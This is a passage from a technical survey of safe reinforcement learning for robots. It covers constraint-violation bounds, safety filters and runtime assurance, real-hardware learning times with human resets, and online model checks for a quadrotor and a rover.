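Constraints seem to slow learning much less if the robot may violate them while learning. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, calculate how many samples are enough to find a policy that is close to optimal and exceeds each constraint's limit by at most a small amount. This number grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a 1% chance of failure, their formula gives only about 23% more samples for 100 constraints than for none. However, their bound grows faster with the number of states than the best bounds for unconstrained learning. A larger problem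 for a rover is that one of their two algorithms tries every action in every state many times, including actions that would drive the rover over the edge.

### Violations that no learner can avoid

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, prove a lower bound for robots that start without a safe policy. Each state has a cost c(s) between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if that cost exceeds a limit τ. They add up the excess at every step:

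C = Σ max( 0, c(sₜ) − τ )

Safe steps do not offset unsafe ones in the total violation. Xiong and colleagues prove that if a learner's expected regret is at most HK/24 (about 4% of the largest possible reward) in every problem, then its expected total violation is at least of order √(ST) in some problem, where T = HK is the total number of steps. A robot can avoid these violations by refusing to explore, but then its regret exceeds the limit in problems where the doubtful states are safe and rewarding.

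A rough calculation shows where √(ST) comes from. Suppose a state exceeds the limit by g and each cost measurement has a random error of about 1. Telling this state from a safe one takes about 1/g² visits, and each visit adds g to the total, so the state contributes about 1/g. That is 10 for g = 0.1 and 100 for g = 0.01, so states that are barely unsafe add the most to the total. If the robot spends T/S steps in each state, the worst value of g is about √(S/T), and all S states together contribute about √(ST).

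The bound is therefore more useful for slight, repeated violations, such as driving a little too fast, than for hazards where one violation can destroy the robot, such as a cliff. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear amount, the total violation of Xiong and colleagues' own algorithm does not keep growing with T. But the algorithm initially treats every state as safe. It learns that an action can lead to a dangerous state only when that happens, and the first time could destroy a rover.

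The two results do not conflict, because Liu and colleagues' zero-violation theorem assumes more knowledge and uses a weaker definition of violation. Xiong and colleagues assume that a safe policy exists but do not give it to the robot. Liu and colleagues do give the robot a safe policy, and they count a violation only when the expected cost of an episode exceeds the budget. Suppose that falling through a cracked floor has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01. The robot could walk through the doorway with a probability of 1% in each episode and have zero violations by Liu and colleagues' definition. By Xiong and colleagues' definition, one step onto a cracked floor is a violation. A safe starting policy would let the robot wait outside but would not reveal whether the floor is sound.

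Xiong and colleagues also prove that safety requirements can unavoidably slow learning. They construct sets of problems in which an algorithm that ignores safety can keep its regret to about T^(1/4), apart from logarithms. Any algorithm that keeps its total violation to order √T has a regret of at least order √(HST) in one of these problems. After 100 million steps, T^(1/4) is 100 and √T is 10,000. Each regret is relative to the best policy under the same rules, so the difference reflects slower learning and not just a lower maximum reward. But these are worst cases built for the proof, and they do not show how much safety would slow a typical robot's learning.

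### Can a filter leave the final reward unchanged?

A safety filter supplies the knowledge that Xiong and colleagues' robot lacks. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the reward a robot can eventually earn. A perfect filter keeps the robot in the largest possible safe set and changes only actions that could take the robot out of it.

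The filter passes every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy gets as much reward with the filter as without it. The robot carries out only safe actions, whatever the learner proposes, so it cannot get more reward than the best safe policy. The learner can treat the filter as part of its environment, so any algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges here. The theorem does not give a speed of convergence, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

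The result holds only if the filter uses the exact boundary of the safe set. If the rover's filter assumes gravel everywhere, it requires 4 m of stopping distance at 2 m/s, even on firm ground. If the best route passes 3 m from the drop at that speed, the rover cannot learn it with this filter, however long it trains. With a limited model, some of the performance lost to safety is therefore permanent unless the robot also improves the filter.

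### Training with and without a filter

In the largest of these comparisons, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 learning agents in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with ten random seeds for each configuration. They tested every finished policy 100 times, both with and without runtime assurance, their term for a safety filter.

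In the docking task, a spacecraft had to approach another one while obeying a speed limit that fell with distance. The filter switched to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined safe set, as in the Simplex architecture. With PPO and motion in two dimensions, the results were:

| Training | Docked, with filter | Docked, without filter | Steps in violation per run, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
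| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, recording the replacement actions | 0% | 0% | 18 |

The third row shows that a policy can become dependent on its filter. When Hamilton and colleagues removed the filter, the policy docked almost as often but broke the speed limits in about two-thirds of its steps. The filter had always slowed the spacecraft down during training, so the policy did not have to learn to do so itself. A small penalty for each intervention nearly eliminated the violations. When the filter simulated the backup controller instead of using a predefined safe set, removing it also reduced docking. The share of runs that ended in docking fell from 92% to 34% for a policy trained without a penalty, and from 73% to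 46% for one trained with a penalty.

The last row is consistent with Phan and colleagues' finding that recording only the backup's actions can ruin learning. Without the filter, those runs lasted about 18 steps, and nearly every step was a violation.

In this docking task, the two arrangements with penalties learned at a similar rate and levelled off at similar rewards, so the filter slowed learning little, if at all. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward matters more than safe exploration, and they rate the penalty without a filter as the most effective arrangement overall. Leaving out the filter is sensible in a simulator, but the unfiltered policy learned from its violations, so engineers would have to use the filter where a violation can destroy the robot.

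Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that filters help PPO more than SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm designed to favour variety in its actions. A filter keeps the results of unsafe actions out of SAC's training data, and without a penalty nothing in the data distinguishes those actions from safe ones. This explanation is plausible, but the docking results are weak evidence for it. In the two-dimensional task with the predefined safe set, SAC docked in at most 6% of runs under any arrangement, and the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind.

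### Fewer steps, more computation

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found a much larger gain in speed. They trained PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie drone in a figure of eight, using a predictive safety filter and five random seeds. Their full method made three changes to ordinary training:

- The filter corrected every unsafe action.
- The program subtracted α times the squared size of each correction from the reward.
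- Episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan.

The permitted area was slightly smaller than the figure of eight, so the drone could not follow the path perfectly without a violation. The highest possible return was 250:

| Training | Training steps in violation | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
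| No changes, best penalty for violations | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |

With all three changes, the drone reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than with ordinary training, and 1.8 times fewer than with the fastest-learning version that penalised violations. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let the filter exceed its limits slightly when it could not otherwise find a plan.

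Each training step took about five times as long to compute, 11.6 ms instead of 2.3 ms, so reaching a return of 200 took roughly twice as much computing time despite requiring fewer steps. The extra computing time slows training in a simulator, which can run as fast as the computer allows. A real drone making 50 decisions per second spends 20 ms on each step anyway, so if its computer can keep up, fewer steps mean less flying time.

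The comparison probably overstates what the corrections alone achieved. Without the changes, the drone could start in a state with no safe way forward, and episodes continued after violations. Hamilton and colleagues warn that such differences can make safe methods look better than they are. When they repeated earlier comparisons on equal terms, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found in their own tests that safe starting states alone greatly improved learning speed, but a robot on a hazardous site usually cannot choose where its next attempt begins.

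The real Crazyflie flew only finished policies, which had been trained in a more realistic simulator. With the filter active, the policy trained with α = 1 scored 316 over five flights. A policy trained without the filter but with a penalty for violations scored 312. The filter therefore helped mainly during training, where it cut the share of steps with violations from 14% to 6%.

### Learning to cooperate with the filter

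A policy that doesn't account for its filter can repeatedly push against a limit while the filter pushes it back, making the robot's movement jerky. Training with the filter can prevent this, but the policy may then depend on the filter. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid both problems by combining a control barrier function with an extra reward during training, then removing the filter when training ends.

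For a robot that directly controls its velocity, the filter limits its speed towards an obstacle to αh, where h is the remaining distance and α is now a rate chosen by engineers. If h is 1 m and α is 0.5 per second, the limit is 0.5 m/s. Suppose the policy proposes 0.8 m/s. The filter reduces this to 0.5 m/s, and the policy receives two penalties. One is the excess speed, 0.3. The other depends on the size of the correction:

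1 − exp( −0.3²/0.5² ) = 0.30

Yang and colleagues multiply the sum by 100, so the penalty for this proposal is about 60 points. Moving towards the goal at full speed earns only 20 points per step.

They trained four versions on a two-dimensional navigation task, each in 4,096 simulated worlds at once, and tested them in 1,000 random worlds:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
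|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Both versions with a filter learned faster and had no violations during training. But without the filter, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. The safety reward accounts for nearly all of the recovery, because the combined version's lead over the safety reward alone, 92.7% to 91.9%, could easily be due to chance. Its lead was clearer when random disturbances affected the motion, at 91.7% to 87.6%. Even so, the combined version failed about eight times as often without the filter as with it.

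Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and removed the filter before testing the real robot. It avoided obstacles when its commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high on which an ordinary policy stumbled. They give no failure rates. Removing the filter saves computation and avoids errors caused by noisy sensors, but it gives up the filter's guarantee.

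Other methods keep the filter and let the policy adapt to it. In FAITH, the filter stays fixed during each update of the task policy, so safety and reward do not produce conflicting updates to the same network. The safety critic and filter keep training on old failures and near misses, which helps them retain information about dangers the current policy no longer encounters.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this separation in a competitive game. Two simulated four-legged robots tried to reach opposite ends of a small field, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the game-playing policy with the filter in place and used both in the matches. The policy won more often than those from eight other safe learning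 methods, with 3,900 games for each pairing. Its reward contained no terms for cooperating with the filter, so it learned to do so from the results of its actions. The matches compared fully trained policies, so they do not show how quickly each method learned.

Removing a filter from training can also make the finished policy worse. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), policies for a pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor chose both their actions and how long to wait before the next one. Training without the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, so the policies acted more often. The cart-pole and quadrotor also strayed further from their targets. The experiment removed the filter and the penalty together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

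### When a filter speeds up learning

A filter is most likely to save time when the reward draws the robot towards danger. Oh and colleagues compared two tasks using a simulated car, with five random seeds for each method. In one, the car earned more by driving fast around a circle close to a wall. In the other, it had to reach a goal among pillars, and the direct route was often safe. Their filter simulated a stop after each proposed action, and the filtered car never broke a safety limit while learning either task. On the circle, it learned much faster than an unfiltered car, which wasted many attempts hitting the wall, and it ended with a higher reward. In the goal task, where an unfiltered car had fewer failures to avoid, the filter made little difference to learning speed. These results exclude the time needed to train the filter, which was also done in a simulator.

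The timing of interventions affects what the robot can learn. Hamilton and colleagues compared Simplex filters, which intervene only at the last moment, with filters that make small corrections as the spacecraft approaches a limit. Early corrections led to successful docking sooner, but the policies took longer to reach a high reward. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that late intervention lets the robot gather more varied data. When the model of a site is poor, however, engineers may need the filter to act early because they cannot be sure when the last safe moment is.

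Filters slowed or harmed learning mainly when the data hid the interventions from the policy. In the docking task, replacing the proposed action in the data stopped PPO from learning, while a penalty for interventions let it learn about as fast as without a filter. Real-DRL's student, however, learned faster from its teacher's actions when it also kept its own experience, so replacement is not always harmful. On a hazardous site, the filter will normally stay on after training, so a policy that depends on it loses little in ordinary operation. A filter failure would be dangerous, though, because the policy may never have learned to slow down near the drop.

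## How fast do real robots learn, and how much human help do they need?

A real robot that takes 20 control steps per second needs almost 14 hours of continuous movement to collect a million steps. A simulator running many copies of the robot can collect that many in under a minute. Even so, real robots have learned to walk, grasp and assemble parts in ten minutes to a few hours. People helped in nearly all of these experiments by putting the robot back after an attempt, correcting its actions or standing by to stop it.

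### Learning to walk from scratch

An early system needed two hours and hundreds of human interventions to teach a Minitaur, a 7 kg four-legged robot, to walk on flat ground. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) tried to remove most of that labour in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*. People had mainly stepped in when the robot left its training area or fell over. To keep the robot inside the area, the team had it learn to walk forwards and backwards in the same session, and before each attempt the program chose the direction that led towards the centre. A Lagrangian method discouraged the robot from tilting more than 15° forwards or backwards and 30° sideways. After a fall, a hand-written controller stood the robot up.

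On flat ground, the robot learned both directions in about 1.5 hours. Two of the three runs needed no help, and in the third, someone had to free the robot from a corner twice. Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats with crevices. On these surfaces, the robot needed 20 to 30 manual resets, or about one every 10 to 15 minutes. Ha and colleagues attribute most of the increase in resets to the smaller training areas, so a robot on open ground might need less help.

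The tilt limit reduced falls in simulated training from over 100 to about 40. On the real Minitaur, each recovery took more than 12 seconds, longer than the attempt itself.

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) cut the training time to about 20 minutes. Their robot, a Unitree A1 with 12 joints, started with random movements and learned to walk in all four runs on a foam-covered floor. It also learned to walk on a memory-foam mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. They used existing algorithms but updated the critic 20 times after every time step, with normalisation to keep it from overfitting to so little data. They also restricted each joint to a range around a default pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without that restriction.

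In early tests on the real robot, the reward depended on speed in the direction the body was facing. The robot learned to dive onto its head, because falling forwards counted as speed. Smith and colleagues fixed this by measuring speed along the ground, but they could do so only because they were there to see the problem and the robot survived it.

After ten minutes on the foam-covered floor, the robot was taking large steps but could not yet keep its balance. Smith and colleagues do not report how many times it fell. The robot had a protective shell. A reset policy from an earlier project stood it up after falls, and people lifted it back when it strayed. These experiments are strong evidence that a small robot can quickly learn to walk where falls do little harm, but much weaker evidence about how a heavy robot would do on bare rock.

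### Continuing from a simulator

Starting with a policy from a simulator avoids the clumsiest early attempts, but further learning can ruin that policy through the downward spiral that As and colleagues observed. The spiral starts when the actor changes before the critic has adjusted to the real physics. For small errors, As and colleagues show that this distorts one actor update by at most

β × C × qᴹ × e

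Here e is the critic's initial error, M is the number of critic updates before each actor update, and q is the fraction of the error that remains after one critic update. β is the actor's learning rate, and C measures how strongly errors in the critic affect the actor. If q is 0.95, 95% of the error remains after one critic update but only 36% after 20. As and colleagues also tried reducing the actor's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001, which cuts the distortion by another factor of 30 but also makes each useful change to the policy smaller.

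They tested three remedies:

- **Retained data:** Training initially draws half of its samples from old data, from the simulator or earlier runs, and gradually reduces this share to zero. The critic's training data then change gradually.
- **Warm start:** If no old data are available, the robot first collects real data with its starting policy, before any updates. The arm and the four-legged robot collected 5,000 steps each. The race car collected 1,250, which takes about 21 seconds of driving.
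- **Delayed policy updates:** The actor changes only once for every 20 critic updates, and with a lower learning rate.

The arm had to lift a cube using a small greyscale camera image, the four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands, and the car had to park at a goal. Each comparison used three random seeds. Without delayed updates, none of the robots improved, even with a warm start. Without a warm start, the Go1 and the car performed noticeably worse, but the arm still learned well. All three robots learned faster when training reused data from more earlier runs.

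On a hazardous site, engineers should use delayed updates first because they require no extra movement from the robot. A warm start also works well there because the robot collects its first data with a policy that engineers have already tested, at least in simulation.

Before learning on hardware, the arm usually found the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it. It then learned to succeed almost every time in about ten minutes, including resets. After 20 trials, the car parked faster and more accurately. The Go1 result needs more caution because As and colleagues deliberately trained its starting policy on a narrow range of speeds, and a policy trained on the full range worked well on the real robot without further learning. As and colleagues do not count falls, collisions or repairs, so their runs are much better evidence of how to keep learning stable than of how much damage learning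 causes.

### Learning with a restricted set of movements

Even a crude simulator can help a robot learn, if the robot uses it to learn movements rather than the task itself. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) did this with a Tiago, a wheeled robot with two arms. Controlling the Tiago directly takes 17 numbers at every step. In simulation, a neural network learned to turn a code of five digits, each with four possible values, into about five seconds of movement. On the real robot, a second network learned the task by choosing codes.

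Each simulated scene took less than 20 minutes to build and contained little more than a whiteboard or a table. The training reward for the movements was

Σ( I(Sᵢ; Zᵢ) − λ I(S₋ᵢ; Zᵢ) )

where Zᵢ is one digit of the code, Sᵢ is the part of the scene it should control, such as the robot's position, and S₋ᵢ is everything else. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With a small λ, such as 0.1, each digit learns to control mainly one thing. Hu and colleagues also subtracted points for large or abrupt movements, collisions and excessive force.

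This makes learning on the robot much easier. In 50 minutes, the robot carried out 30,000 control steps but made only about 600 choices, each from 1,024 codes. Hu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: wiping a whiteboard, wiping it with an obstacle in the way, pushing rubbish into a tray and sweeping it into a bag. The totals were:

| Method | Successes in 40 tests after training | Safety violations during training |
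|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 33 | 5 |
| Learning from scratch on the robot | 0 | 45 |
| Simulator policy without further learning | 8 | – |
| Simulator policy with further learning on the robot | 9 | 130 |

SLAC was clearly safer, but it still averaged one violation for every 40 minutes of learning. Four of the five violations occurred in the task with the obstacle, a waste bin missing from the simulator. A set of movements can steer the robot away from dangers in the simulated scene, but it protects the robot much less from dangers the engineers left out. Hu and colleagues leave automatic resets to future work.

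### Making the simulator's policy more cautious

Engineers can also make the starting policy safer before the robot uses it. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, modify domain randomisation. At each step, their program predicts the next state with several versions of the physics and adds a penalty for disagreement to the safety cost:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ Σ Var( predicted next state )

The sum covers all the state variables, Var is the variance among the predictions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three versions of the rover brake at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s². Their predictions agree while the rover holds its speed at 2 m/s, but after it brakes for 0.1 s, the predicted speeds are 1.95, 1.90 and 1.85 m/s. This variance raises the safety cost of routes that depend on braking.

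If the penalty is large enough to cover the worst difference between simulation and reality, the theorem guarantees that the policy's expected cost on the real robot stays within its limit. In both SPiDR and SOOPER, engineers have to choose λ before they know how large that difference is, and the penalty can be too small where all the versions make the same mistake.

On a real race car and a Unitree Go1, SPiDR kept the average cost within its limits. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on both robots. SPiDR's more cautious policy also earned a higher reward on the car, because the ordinary policy often overshot the goal. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed all its trials without falling, whereas with RAMU, a competing method, it followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. Each policy had five trials on the car or ten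 on the Go1, so rare failures could have gone unnoticed. In simulation, comparing eight versions of the physics was enough to keep the cost within its limits and added little training time.

SPiDR's policies did not change on the real robots. Such a policy could be a cautious starting point for learning, like the prior in SOOPER's race-car test, but the robot would still need protection once it started to learn.

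Safety also depends on how well the robot carries out its policy's commands. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study a drone whose policy chooses a tilt and whose conventional controller then tries to produce it. The policy learns on a simplified model in which the tilt is always exact. If it is safe there with probability at least 1 − δ, the full system is safe with probability at least

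1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

where e₀ is the initial error in the tilt, α is the fraction of error that remains after each step, and D limits the total change in the commanded tilt during the run. β measures how much such changes add to the error, and L how strongly the error affects the drone's motion. With δ = 0.01, L = 0.5, e₀ = 0, β = 0.1, D = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the guaranteed probability is 94%. Doubling D, for example with a run twice as long, lowers it to 89%. The theorem applies to a fixed policy, and it assumes that the simplified model is otherwise correct.

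### Learning to undo an attempt

Most of these methods need many attempts from similar starting positions. If a robot falls into a hole or knocks an object out of reach, it collects no more useful data until someone resets it. Learning without resets can fail even when nothing is dangerous. A simulated robot had to swing a ball into a cup. Once it had caught the ball, it earned the most reward by leaving it in the cup, so it never learned to swing it in reliably from below.

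Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a reset policy alongside the task policy. The reset policy earns reward for returning the robot to its starting conditions, and its critic estimates whether it could do so after each proposed action. The method works as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. If the critic's estimate is above a threshold, the robot takes the action and continues with the task.
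3. If not, the reset policy takes over and tries to return the robot to the start.
4. If it fails in a set number of attempts, the program calls for a manual reset.

If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the critic's estimate is roughly the probability that the robot will get back. Moldovan and Abbeel similarly define safety as being able to return home, but here the robot learns the way back from experience. As the reset policy improves, the program lets the robot go farther.

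In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to learn. In a puck-pushing task, the method halved manual resets compared with resetting after every attempt. For a simulated robot running near a cliff, it cut them about tenfold and led to a higher final reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the robot wasted less time in states it could not leave.

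All these tests were in simulation. The reset policy started with no knowledge of which states were recoverable, so it still had to get stuck sometimes to learn. On a site that nobody can reach, engineers would have to supply a reset policy that already works close to the start and let the robot extend it from there.

### What human correction adds

Human correction can make learning on hardware much faster. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches a robot arm practise and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse. The operator first provides 20 to 30 demonstrations. The program adds later corrections to both the demonstrations and the robot's own data, and draws half its training samples from each set. Because the demonstration set is small, a correction influences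 training far more than an ordinary step does.

The operator steps in when the arm is stuck or heading for a state it cannot recover from. Interventions are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long interventions that finish the task, because these make the critic overestimate future reward.

The tasks included inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task, compared with an average of about 50% for imitation learning from the same amount of human data. It also averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for imitation learning, so the arms learned to do more than copy people. Live correction was impractical for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so the robot learned that task from 30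 demonstrations and its own attempts.

### General-purpose robot models

By 2026, researchers were using online learning to improve vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. A VLA model can often already do part of a job, so the robot needs less random exploration. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) trains a small actor and critic that use the large model's internal representation. On four real tasks, including fastening a zip tie and plugging in an Ethernet cable, success rates rose significantly within minutes to a few hours. The robot also completed the hardest part of the task up to three times as fast.

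In *EXPO-FT* (2026), a small network edits a large model's actions. If necessary, engineers first use demonstrations to raise the model's success rate to about 40%. During online learning, a human operator can replace individual actions within a planned sequence. A later version of the method, in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), needed no human intervention during training. With at most ten minutes of robot data, it raised the average success rate from 42% to 97%.

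*BEE* (2026) calls human corrections indispensable for tasks where an error of a few millimetres can undo all earlier progress. Its program learns how people would correct each proposed action and how consistent those corrections are. If corrections vary by 1 mm sideways but 5 mm vertically, the program weights the sideways direction 25 times as heavily, leaving the robot freer to explore vertically. The method averaged 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for Xu and colleagues' method, and needed the least human intervention on all three real tasks.

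The ten-minute result shows that a robot that starts with a reasonably good policy can sometimes learn without corrections, though someone may still have to reset the task or be ready to stop the robot.

### When nobody can reach the robot

The experiments relied on different combinations of human work and technical protection:

| Experiment | What people did during learning | What limited dangerous actions |
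|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Freed the robot when it got stuck | A learned tilt limit |
| Smith and colleagues | Lifted the robot back into its area | A restricted range for each joint |
| As and colleagues | Reset the robots | Human supervision |
| Luo and colleagues | Corrected actions and reset some tasks | The operator and a controller that limited contact forces |
| *EXPO-FT* | Corrected individual actions | The operator's corrections |

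On a remote site, the robot would have to stand up, free itself and return to a starting point unaided. An onboard backup controller would have to stop dangerous actions in place of a person, as Real-DRL's teacher did on a four-legged robot. People could still review recordings and send new demonstrations between attempts, but they could not take over in an emergency.

The robot would also have to measure its own success. For HIL-SERL, people typically labelled about 1,200 examples per task to train a program to recognise success, which would be difficult on a site nobody had seen. A rough measure may be enough for walking. Smith and colleagues' outdoor robot estimated its speed from its own sensors, and it learned even though the estimates were consistently too low. But engineers would need to test the reward somewhere safe first, in case it encourages unwanted behaviour such as diving head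 first.

Researchers also need a different measure of human help. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which tests a method of learning from corrections, reports the average share of steps that a person controls. Someone who takes over for a total of 36 seconds in an hour controls only 1% of the steps, but one of those takeovers may have saved the robot. For a remote site, the time until the robot first needs rescuing is more informative. Ha and colleagues' early experiment still stands out by that measure, because in two runs the Minitaur learned for about 1.5 hours without any help, but it was on flat ground and powered by an overhead cable.

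## What happens when the robot or its surroundings change?

A robot that works alone for months will face rain, wear and damage, any of which can invalidate a safety guarantee.

Suppose rain soaks the ground where the rover has been working safely and halves its braking to 0.5 m/s², as loose gravel does. At 2 m/s, the rover now needs 4 m to stop instead of 2 m, so the safe set that engineers computed for dry ground is wrong. The proof behind that set is still correct, but it assumes the brakes deliver at least 1 m/s².

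The rover may also detect weaker braking too late. A Simplex monitor steps in only when hard braking is the last safe option. If the learner has not braked earlier, the rover first detects the problem about 2 m from the drop, when it needs 4 m to stop. Short brake tests on open ground would reveal the change sooner. A drone can continuously compare its motion with the model's prediction because its motors are always running.

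### Checking the model during operation

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built this comparison into reachability analysis. Their quadrotor learned to fly up and down without hitting the floor or ceiling. They modelled its motion as

vertical acceleration = k_T u + g + k₀ + d(s)

where u is the motor command, g is gravity, k_T and k₀ are constants measured on the ground, and d is everything the model leaves out. The full method works as follows:

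1. The program subtracts the predicted acceleration from the measured one, which gives d for the current state.
2. From many such measurements, a Gaussian process calculates a range for d in every state. Each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value.
3. Reachability analysis assumes the worst value in each range. It calculates V, the distance from danger that the quadrotor can guarantee, and the safest action in each state.
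4. During flight, new measurements update λ, the probability that d in the current state is still within the range from step 2.
5. The learner stays in control only while V is positive and λ is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the quadrotor takes the safest action.

The rover could use the same check. Suppose earlier tests gave a 95% range for its braking of 0.8 to 1.2 m/s². New tests on damp ground move the estimate to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that the true value is still in the old range is then

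λ = P( 0.8 ≤ braking ≤ 1.2 ) = 0.69.

With a threshold of 0.8, the rover would brake at once, even if the old safe set gave it plenty of room.

Recalculating the safe set can take seconds or minutes, while updating λ is fast enough to do in flight. The quick check protects the robot until the program has a new safe set, which may be smaller or larger than the old one.

The quick check gives only a local guarantee. With probability at least λ, the safest action keeps V from falling at that moment, but the model may be wrong again a moment later. Fisac and colleagues also derive a stronger check. Lines of equal V surround the danger like contours on a map, and the robot must cross every contour between itself and the danger before it can fail. If the model's ranges are correct everywhere on one of those contours, the safest action can stop the robot there, however wrong the model is elsewhere.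 But their numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, too few to check a contour quickly and thoroughly, so the quadrotor used the local check.

### The quadrotor and the fan

In the first flight, the learner began with all its settings at zero and let the quadrotor fall. The safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it above the floor. After about a minute, the quadrotor could roughly follow a path that dipped to 10 cm above the floor. The safety controller's interventions slowed learning at first because the data contained little information about how the quadrotor would respond to the learner's own commands.

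In the second flight, the program recalculated its safe set after 10 seconds of data. The surroundings had not changed, but the new set was too large because the program had too little data. The check detected this error when the measured values of d soon approached the edge of the predicted range. As a result, λ fell and the safety controller repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, the program calculated a safe set between the first two in size, and these interventions stopped.

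In the third flight, someone switched on a fan on the floor about 45 seconds after the start. The quadrotor hit the floor several times without the check. With the check, it detected the unexpected force, turned back and stayed out of the affected area. The program did not recalculate the safe set during this flight, so the improvement came from the quick check alone.

The demonstration is convincing, but Fisac and colleagues show only one flight with the check and one without. Motion-capture cameras tracked the quadrotor, and its model had only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. The fan's effect also grew towards the floor, so the quadrotor met a weak disturbance before a strong one. A rover that drives onto a sheet of ice may get no such warning. In the theory, the disturbance d is a fixed function of the state, which does not cover a fan that someone switches on during the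 flight. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input, so that old measurements count for less.

In *A General Framework to Increase Safety of Learning Algorithms for Dynamical Systems*, Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020) instead update the safe region each time the backup controller takes over, based on whether it succeeds. This avoids modelling the disturbance but means accepting some failures.

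### Three ways to adapt

Retreating can keep the robot intact, but the robot also has to learn to work in the new conditions. One option is to train a policy beforehand to infer the conditions from the robot's recent movements. In rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a neural network estimates a compact description of the conditions from recent states and actions, and the policy adjusts the robot's gait to match. For example, if a foot slips further than usual, the estimate changes within moments. The networks don't change after training, so this works only for conditions similar to those in training.

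Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, tested this limit in simulation. They trained policies on flat ground while varying the robot's mass, motor strength, friction and delays, and tested the policies on similar ground, on rugged ground and on a surface far more slippery than any in training. RMA and a method that searched a learned set of behaviours for the best one both did well on the similar ground but much worse on the other two surfaces. A policy that continued training with reinforcement learning kept improving on all three. Smith and colleagues chose conditions outside the training range, so the test shows what happens when designers fail to foresee a change, but not how often they fail to do so.

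Continued learning also worked on a real Unitree A1. Policies trained in simulation made the robot trip, twitch or fall. With further training, it learned to pace forwards and backwards on a lawn in less than two hours, and to step sideways on carpet, a doormat and memory foam in less than two and a half hours each. These times include battery changes and handling malfunctions. A learned recovery policy stood the robot up after every fall, so it could keep learning, which a rover that fell off a cliff could not.

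Adaptive control is the third option. Engineers write equations with a few unknown numbers, and the controller corrects those numbers as it operates. For the rover, the equation might be

braking = θ × brake command

with θ = 1 on dry ground. Suppose a command of 1 now produces only 0.5 m/s², and the controller moves its estimate of θ halfway towards each new measurement. The estimate goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.625 and 0.56, so three measurements correct most of the error.

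Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, note that adaptive control has a strong record, including proofs of optimal control under changing conditions. But the traditional methods need equations of a particular form, often linear in the unknown numbers. If hard braking makes the wheels dig into wet soil and lose grip, no single value of θ will be right. Model-free versions don't need such equations, but they typically have to relearn when earlier conditions return.

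### Aircraft that change in flight

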